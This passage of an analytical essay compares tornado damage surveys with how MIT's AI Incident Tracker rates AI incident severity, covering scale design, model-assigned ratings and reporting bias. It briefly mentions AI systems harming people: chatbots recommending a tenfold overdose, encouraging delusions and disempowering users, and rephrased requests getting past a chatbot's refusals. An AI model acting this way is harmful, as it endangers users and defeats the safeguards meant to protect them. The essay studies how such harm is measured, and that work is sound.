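Researchers can check for such effects if they can rate old and new events by the same rules. Lyza and colleagues could test a threshold of 190 mph because surveyors had recorded an estimated wind speed for each tornado. If the record had contained only each tornado's class, they could not have distinguished an EF4 tornado with 195 mph winds from one with 170 mph winds.

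Photographs and notes on construction are even more useful, because they let a reviewer question the estimated wind speed itself. Surveyors try to arrive within a day, before people clear the debris. They can now use a phone to photograph each damaged object and record its location, type, degree of damage and estimated wind speed, and a central server stores the results. Many older entries give little more than the date, time, place, path and rating, so reviewers may be unable to correct those ratings even with a better understanding of how houses fail.

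Before adopting a revised scale, its designers could also ask surveyors to rate a sample of past events under both sets of rules. The Texas Tech team compared the scales using written descriptions of damage, so it could not see how surveyors would apply the new rules to real tornadoes. A trial with stored surveys might have shown that houses that had been swept away were dropping from class 5 to class 4. It would not have shown that surveyors would become stricter several years later, so someone would need to repeat the trial from time to time with the same sample.

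Any re-rating also has to cover the whole period under study. A reviewer who looked only at tornadoes since 2013 might find several that should have been rated EF5, but would miss the ratings from earlier decades that were too high. The revised record would then show violent tornadoes becoming more common, even if their true number had stayed the same.

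## Can AI incident severity be rated from observed harm?

Tornado surveyors use damage to estimate wind speed. People who rate AI incidents usually skip that kind of inference and rate the harm itself. This is easier, but the rating then depends on who happened to be exposed and how much of the harm journalists reported.

### The scale in use

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of each AIID incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of 13 types of harm. Ten of the types come from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) described that framework but left severity for a later version, so the tracker's makers had to add their own levels. They later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual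 exploitation.

MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* gives thresholds for the ten original types. The table shows four of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | None to $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to noticeable bias |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Clear to systemic discrimination |
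| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Over 1 million people | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global loss of privacy | Systemic oppression worldwide |

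The labels can be misleading, since the scale classifies severe injuries to a pedestrian caused by a robotaxi as "minor" physical harm. A $20 billion loss doesn't fit any level, because level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. The discrimination thresholds have no numbers, and the word "systemic" appears at levels 2, 4 and 5.

The levels also have to cover everything from a bruise to the end of civilisation, so they are very wide. A crash that kills one person and a crash that kills 90 are both level 3. Wide levels suit a panel of experts forecasting catastrophes, which is how *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used them. They are less useful for telling whether self-driving cars caused more harm this year than last year.

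Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, point out that the levels are ordinal. They rank incidents, but the gap between 1 and 2 need not equal the gap between 4 and 5, so averages are close to meaningless. An incident that killed two million people and one that hurt nobody have an average physical rating of 3, the same as two incidents that killed one person each. Reporting how many incidents reached each level is safer.

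### How far the ratings can be trusted

A language model assigns the ratings. When Mylius (2025) described the tool in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first read all the reports on an incident, summarised them and listed the harms. It then rated each harm from the list alone, because the commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision, so a reviewer could see where it had gone wrong.

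Spot-checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents were rated one or two levels away from a human's rating. A few were much further off, sometimes because the reports were inconsistent or thin. Disagreement was more common for types of harm that depend on wording than for those with numbers. Hoffmann and Frase had expected something similar, because a third party can verify a broken arm or a lost salary, but reasonable people disagree about whether a loss of trust is harm.

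An error rate of 20 per cent distorts counts most at the levels with few incidents. Suppose 1,000 incidents belong at level 2 and 50 at level 3, and the model rates 10 per cent of each group one level too high and 10 per cent one level too low. Then 40 of the level 3 incidents are rated correctly, but 100 level 2 incidents are also rated level 3, so the recorded count is 140 instead of 50. If the number of level 2 incidents doubles, the recorded count at level 3 rises to 240, although the true number is still 50. Rating errors distort counts of tornadoes in the same way.

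MIT now describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts, and says that an article on this is forthcoming. How reassuring that is depends on how well experts agree, and other studies of AI incidents suggest that they often don't:

- In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators and a language model labelled how people had responded to incidents in 300 records. The model agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other.
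- Jiao and colleagues had people code 150 incidents involving children. Agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for what had gone wrong and for which incidents to flag as worst cases.
- *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) compared a model's labels with one researcher's on 100 incidents. They disagreed on 22, and Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.53. The paper considers this good enough to describe a trend but not to test whether something changed at a particular time.

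None of these studies rated severity, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that matching a human expert is a low standard for some judgements about news reports.

A change of model could also shift the ratings. Mylius's tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, and a newer version might rate the same incidents as more or less severe. If the tracker's makers used the newer version only for new incidents, severity would appear to change on the date of the upgrade, much as tornado ratings changed when surveyors began applying the Enhanced Fujita scale more strictly. But a language model can re-rate the whole database, which no team of surveyors could do, and Mylius gives this as one reason for automating the work.

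### What "negligible" includes

MIT notes that level 1 includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. In Giudici and colleagues' data, for example, the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes have a rating of 4 for direct physical harm and 1 for malicious content, because no malicious content was involved. Of the 1,498 incidents in the tracker in June 2026, 1,166 had a rating of 1 for direct financial harm. Some of those incidents caused no financial loss, some caused losses of a few thousand dollars, and others may have caused large losses that no journalist reported.

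Tornado surveyors now avoid this problem with the EFU ("unknown") rating. *Project Severe Weather Archive of the Philippines (SWAP). Part 1* (2024) describes an archive of more than 300 tornadoes, about half of which had to be rated EFU. If the researchers had entered zeros instead, users would have concluded that most Philippine tornadoes were weak. An older severity field in the AI Incident Database did have an "unclear/unknown" value, which applied to 16 incidents.

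Mixing "no harm" with "little harm" can also create an apparent trend. An earlier dashboard of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* reported that toxic and malicious content had become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. Suppose that 20 of 100 incidents involve such content in one year and 50 of 100 in a later year, that the content is no worse, and that only the incidents without it are rated "negligible". The number of negligible ratings falls from 80 to 50 because more incidents involve such content. To show that the content had become worse, an analyst would have to leave out the incidents that didn't involve any.

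Adding new types of harm causes a similar problem. An earlier page of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists only the ten original types, and three more have since been added. If an analyst uses each incident's highest rating across all types, the additions can raise that rating but never lower it.

The ratings also depend on how much the model is allowed to infer. The tracker has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the reports only imply. Giudici and colleagues calculated a score for each that rises as more incidents are rated at the upper levels. The score for financial harm was 0.31 for direct ratings and 0.37 for inferred ones. The score for environmental harm was 0.25 for both, since almost every incident was at the bottom of the scale.

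### Have self-driving incidents become more severe?

Abraham and colleagues tried to measure a trend in severity. In an appendix, they weight each of the AIID's 75 self-driving incidents by its rating.

| Rating | Weight | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 44% |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 52% |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 4% |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Abraham and colleagues added up the weights for each month and fitted a straight line. The number of incidents showed no trend (p = 0.775). The weighted total rose by 0.011 a month (p = 0.078), meaning that a slope at least this steep would appear about 8 per cent of the time if there were no real trend. They suggest that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact without becoming more frequent.

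Their own description of the ratings is a good reason to doubt this. They used a field that records an incident's overall impact on national security, not the harm it did to people. Neither the driver killed in a Tesla on Autopilot in May 2016 nor the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in March 2018 led to a rating of "severe", or even "substantial". The three substantial incidents were a navigation app that directed drivers towards wildfires, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software, and the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. (The appendix dates the last one to January 2023, nine months too early.)

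The result also depends heavily on how those two deaths are rated. If the slope is in weighted points per month, as its size suggests, rating both fatal incidents "severe" would turn the rise of 0.011 into a fall of about 0.005, because both happened in the first half of the period. On the tracker's physical-harm scale, one death is only "substantial". With a weight of 10 for each, the slope would stay positive, between 0.008 and 0.009. The direction of the trend therefore depends on whether one death counts as much as 50 negligible incidents or 10, which can't be determined from the data.

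Because 96 per cent of incidents fall in the lowest two levels, there is little variation in severity to analyse. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend scales designed for crashes, such as the one American police use to record whether someone was killed, badly hurt or unhurt.

### The same fault with different consequences

Suppose a chatbot recommends 50 milligrams of a drug when the right dose is 5. In one case, a hospital clinician recognises the mistake and prescribes 5. In another, a patient at home takes all 50 and spends a week in hospital. On the tracker's scale, the first case did no harm and the second did "minor" harm, although the chatbot's mistake and the underlying hazard were the same in both.

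The amount of harm can therefore change even if the system stays the same. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 such answers a year. In the first year, 900 go to clinicians, who catch 99 per cent of them, and 100 go to patients, half of whom take the dose, so 9 + 50 = 59 people are harmed. The next year, more patients consult the chatbot themselves, and each group gets 500 answers. Now 5 + 250 = 255 people are harmed, although the answers are just as bad and no more numerous. A regulator who looked only at the harm might blame a new version of the model, when the useful response would be to stop the chatbot from giving doses to people who can't check them.

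Other fields record actual and potential harm separately. *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments* (2022) gives every workplace incident an actual and a potential injury level, where 0 means no injury, 4 means one death and 5 means several deaths. If a hammer falls from scaffolding and lands beside a worker, the actual level might be 0 and the potential level 4. Hoffmann and Frase distinguish between harm that definitely occurred, harm that had a reasonable probability of occurring, and near misses, where harm was imminent. The AIID's older severity field combined actual and potential harm in one rating. Its "Severe" rating covered both incidents that gravely injured or killed a few people and incidents that almost did.

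Gomez and colleagues include a real incident among their ten test cases. Security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at level 2 or 3, and the potential harm at level 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first.

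### A damage survey for AI incidents

No published study appears to have rated AI incidents the way surveyors rate tornadoes, so the method below is a proposal. The person rating an incident would record what the system did, who or what was exposed, what protections were in place and the extent of the harm. The first three correspond roughly to the tornado, the building and the quality of its construction.

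| | Clinician's case | Patient's case |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Recommended 50 mg instead of 5 mg | Recommended 50 mg instead of 5 mg |
| Who was exposed | One hospital patient | One person at home |
| What stood in the way | A clinician's check, which worked | Nothing |
| How far the harm went | Nobody took the dose | The person took it and recovered in hospital |
| Harm done | Level 1 | Level 2 |
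| Hazard if nobody intervenes | Level 2–3 | Level 2–3 |

The last row assumes that, according to toxicologists, such an overdose usually causes serious illness and sometimes death. It describes the danger to one person. A surveyor should separately record exposure, meaning how many people received the same answer.

If a news report of the patient's case didn't mention the dose, the surveyor could infer only a range for the hazard, level 2 or higher. *Twister After Dark* (2026), a survey of a tornado in the Philippine city of Iloilo, uses open-ended ratings like this. On the International Fujita (IF) scale, a newer scale that includes half-steps, an uprooted strong tree indicates a tornado of at least IF1.5. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends estimating future AI risks in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

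The protections an attack defeats help set a lower limit on its capability. A cloned voice that fools a stranger could be crude, but one that fools the victim's mother must be better, and one that also passes a bank's voice check must be better still. A surveyor could compile a list of such tests, each with its own lower limit, as engineers have done for damage to barns and houses. But a successful fraud doesn't show how much more the clone could have done.

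**Hazard ratings should exclude deaths.** *Localized Tornado Outbreak at the Upstream of a Tropical Easterly Wave* (2026), another Philippine survey, reports fatalities as an effect of the tornado and does not use them as evidence of its strength. A weak tornado can kill someone in a flimsy hut. Likewise, mildly bad advice from an AI system may contribute to a death if the recipient is already very ill. Rating either hazard by the death would exaggerate it.

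Severity ratings should allow "unknown". If a report of the clinician's case said only that a doctor had corrected a chatbot, the surveyor should rate the harm as negligible and the hazard as unknown. Analysts can still use incomplete ratings by calculating a range. Suppose that, among 100 incidents, 10 have a hazard of at least level 3, 25 have a range that starts lower but includes level 3, and 20 are unknown. Then between 10 and 55 of the incidents reached level 3. That range is wide, but a single figure would hide the uncertainty.

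A severity rating is easier to check when the evidence behind it is kept. The Camarines Norte survey of the September 2025 outbreak in the Philippines lists the object, the degree of damage and the rating for every photograph. It also explains why the surveyors raised two ratings above the standard value, and notes that the highest rating rests on a single object, while three independent kinds of object support a rating of at least IF2. The equivalent evidence for an AI incident would be the user's question, the system's answer, the date, the model version and the safeguards in force. The tracker's stored justifications are a start, but they let a reviewer check only the reasoning and can't supply facts that the article left out.

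The Iloilo survey gives a rating of IF2 and notes that this corresponds roughly to EF2. MIT could likewise publish both old and new ratings for the same incidents whenever it changes its scale or its language model, so that users can see how much of any change in ratings comes from the method.

In Iloilo, radar gave an independent check on when and where the tornado had struck. AI surveyors may have an equivalent. Testers could put the patient's question to the same version of the chatbot 1,000 times and count how often it recommended 50 milligrams. That count wouldn't depend on whether anyone had been hurt or whether a newspaper had reported it. The developer would need to keep old versions available, along with their settings and safeguards.

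Hazard ratings would probably be less reliable than harm ratings, because the rater has to imagine what could have happened. Jiao and colleagues' coders found it harder to agree on worst cases than on types of harm. Cautious database maintainers would publish both ratings without combining them.

### Why AI has no wind speed

Britain's tornado scale, unlike the American one, is supposed to be purely a scale of wind speed. *A Derivation of the power Dissipation Index Using Peak Virtual Power* (2021) notes that in practice both rely almost entirely on damage. But users of both scales agree that they are trying to estimate wind speed, whatever the tornado hits, and would measure it directly if they could.

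Such agreement makes it possible to correct a scale. The international scale for nuclear accidents runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to represent roughly ten times as much released radiation as the one below. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) compared the scores with a continuous measure and found that Fukushima would have needed a score of 10.6 to fit the pattern of the other accidents. Researchers could tell that the scale was too short only because they had another way to measure severity.

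Nothing comparable exists for AI. A wrong dose, a leaked medical file and a biased loan decision have no common unit, so each needs its own hazard scale. Mylius does not claim that a level means the same thing for different types of harm. Saeri and colleagues suspect that it doesn't. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which shares a level with one million deaths, might be closer in severity to 100 million. At level 3, the table equates one death with the loss of $1 million. This is a moral judgement rather than a measurement, and some people would accept it while others would find it grotesque.

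Deliberate attackers also choose their targets. The buildings a tornado hits are a fairly random test of its strength, but a fraudster looks for people with no protection. If cloned voices rarely defeat a bank's checks, the checks may be too good for them, or criminals may not be trying because easier victims are available. The lower limits from a damage survey will therefore tend to be too low for deliberate attacks.

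AI systems also keep changing, as Wisakanto and colleagues emphasise, and so do attacks on them. A chatbot may refuse a request in June but comply in July because someone has found a new way to phrase it. A hazard rating therefore needs a date and a version number, and it may soon be obsolete.

### Harm spread over many small events

Rating each incident separately can miss harm that is small for each person but large in total. If software errors cost a million people $50 each, each loss is negligible on the tracker's scale, but the $50 million total is level 3. The rating depends on whether an editor records the losses as one incident or a million, though most likely no editor would record them at all. MIT says its scale doesn't capture diffuse harms such as the loss of jobs.

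Gomez and colleagues' stress tests show how this affects decisions. They applied eight criteria to each of their ten cases to decide whether it should be escalated to international authorities, and one criterion required a harm rating of at least level 4. Two of the cases consisted of many small events: the sexualised images that Grok users made, and psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. No single image or conversation came close to level 4, but OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

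Grouping events with a common cause solved part of the problem, and both cases ended in escalation. But Gomez and colleagues also report that neither case reached level 4 for any single type of harm by the scale's numerical descriptions. Both reached level 3 for several types, and the scale has no rule for combining them. The assessors must have gone beyond the written thresholds to get the result they thought right, and another team might not have. The tested scale also had no good description for emotional dependence or loss of dignity, though the tracker's newer category of psychological harm may help.

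Some of this harm can't be counted as an incident because it has no beginning or end, so Gomez and colleagues want to monitor its rate. They cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, in which fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the user. That share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A rate like this is much better evidence of a trend than a few news stories, but it isn't comparable with OpenAI's figure because the two companies measured different things. Setting a threshold for alarm would first require agreed definitions and then continuous measurement.

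They also propose adjusting severity for the people affected, since a chatbot that encourages a delusion does more harm to someone with psychosis. In a damage survey, people's vulnerability belongs in the record of who was exposed. Including it in the hazard rating would make the same chatbot look more dangerous whenever its users were more vulnerable.

### Why recorded incidents look worse than real ones

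Even if every recorded incident were rated perfectly, the ratings would overstate average severity, because severe incidents are more likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent chronic ones. For example, if 1,000 incidents happened each year and 1 per cent were fatal, we would expect more than 1 per cent of the recorded incidents to be fatal.

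| | Minor | Serious | Fatal | Fatal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1% |
| Reporting probability | 1% | 20% | 90% | |
| Recorded in year 1 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 25% |
| Recorded in year 2, if 5% of minor incidents are reported | 45 | 18 | 9 | 12.5% |

The year 1 record makes AI incidents look 25 times as deadly as they are. In year 2, someone starts searching for minor cases, and the fatal share of recorded incidents halves although nothing has become safer. If news fatigue instead led the press to cover only a third as many minor incidents as in year 1, the fatal share would rise to 30 per cent.

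An analyst who knew the reporting probability for each severity level could correct for this by dividing each recorded number by it, which turns the 9 minor incidents of year 1 back into 900. But the result depends most on the probability for minor incidents, which is the hardest to establish. An analyst who believed that 2 per cent of minor incidents were reported would estimate 450 of them and put the fatal share at 1.8 per cent instead of 1. An audit that samples cases at random could supply these probabilities if it finds enough cases at each level.

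The same selection hides cases where protection worked. In the first year of the chatbot example, 59 of the 1,000 wrong doses harmed someone and 941 didn't. If half of the harmful cases and 1 in 100 of the harmless ones reached a database, it would hold about 30 harmful cases and 9 harmless ones. Its users would conclude that such advice causes harm three times out of four, instead of the true 6 per cent of the time, and they would have almost no evidence of how many patients the clinicians had protected.

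Nuclear regulators reduce this bias by collecting reports of failed safeguards whether or not anyone is hurt. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how an American utility notified the regulator in 2024 because a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. There was no radioactive release to contain, so a newspaper would have had little reason to report the failure.
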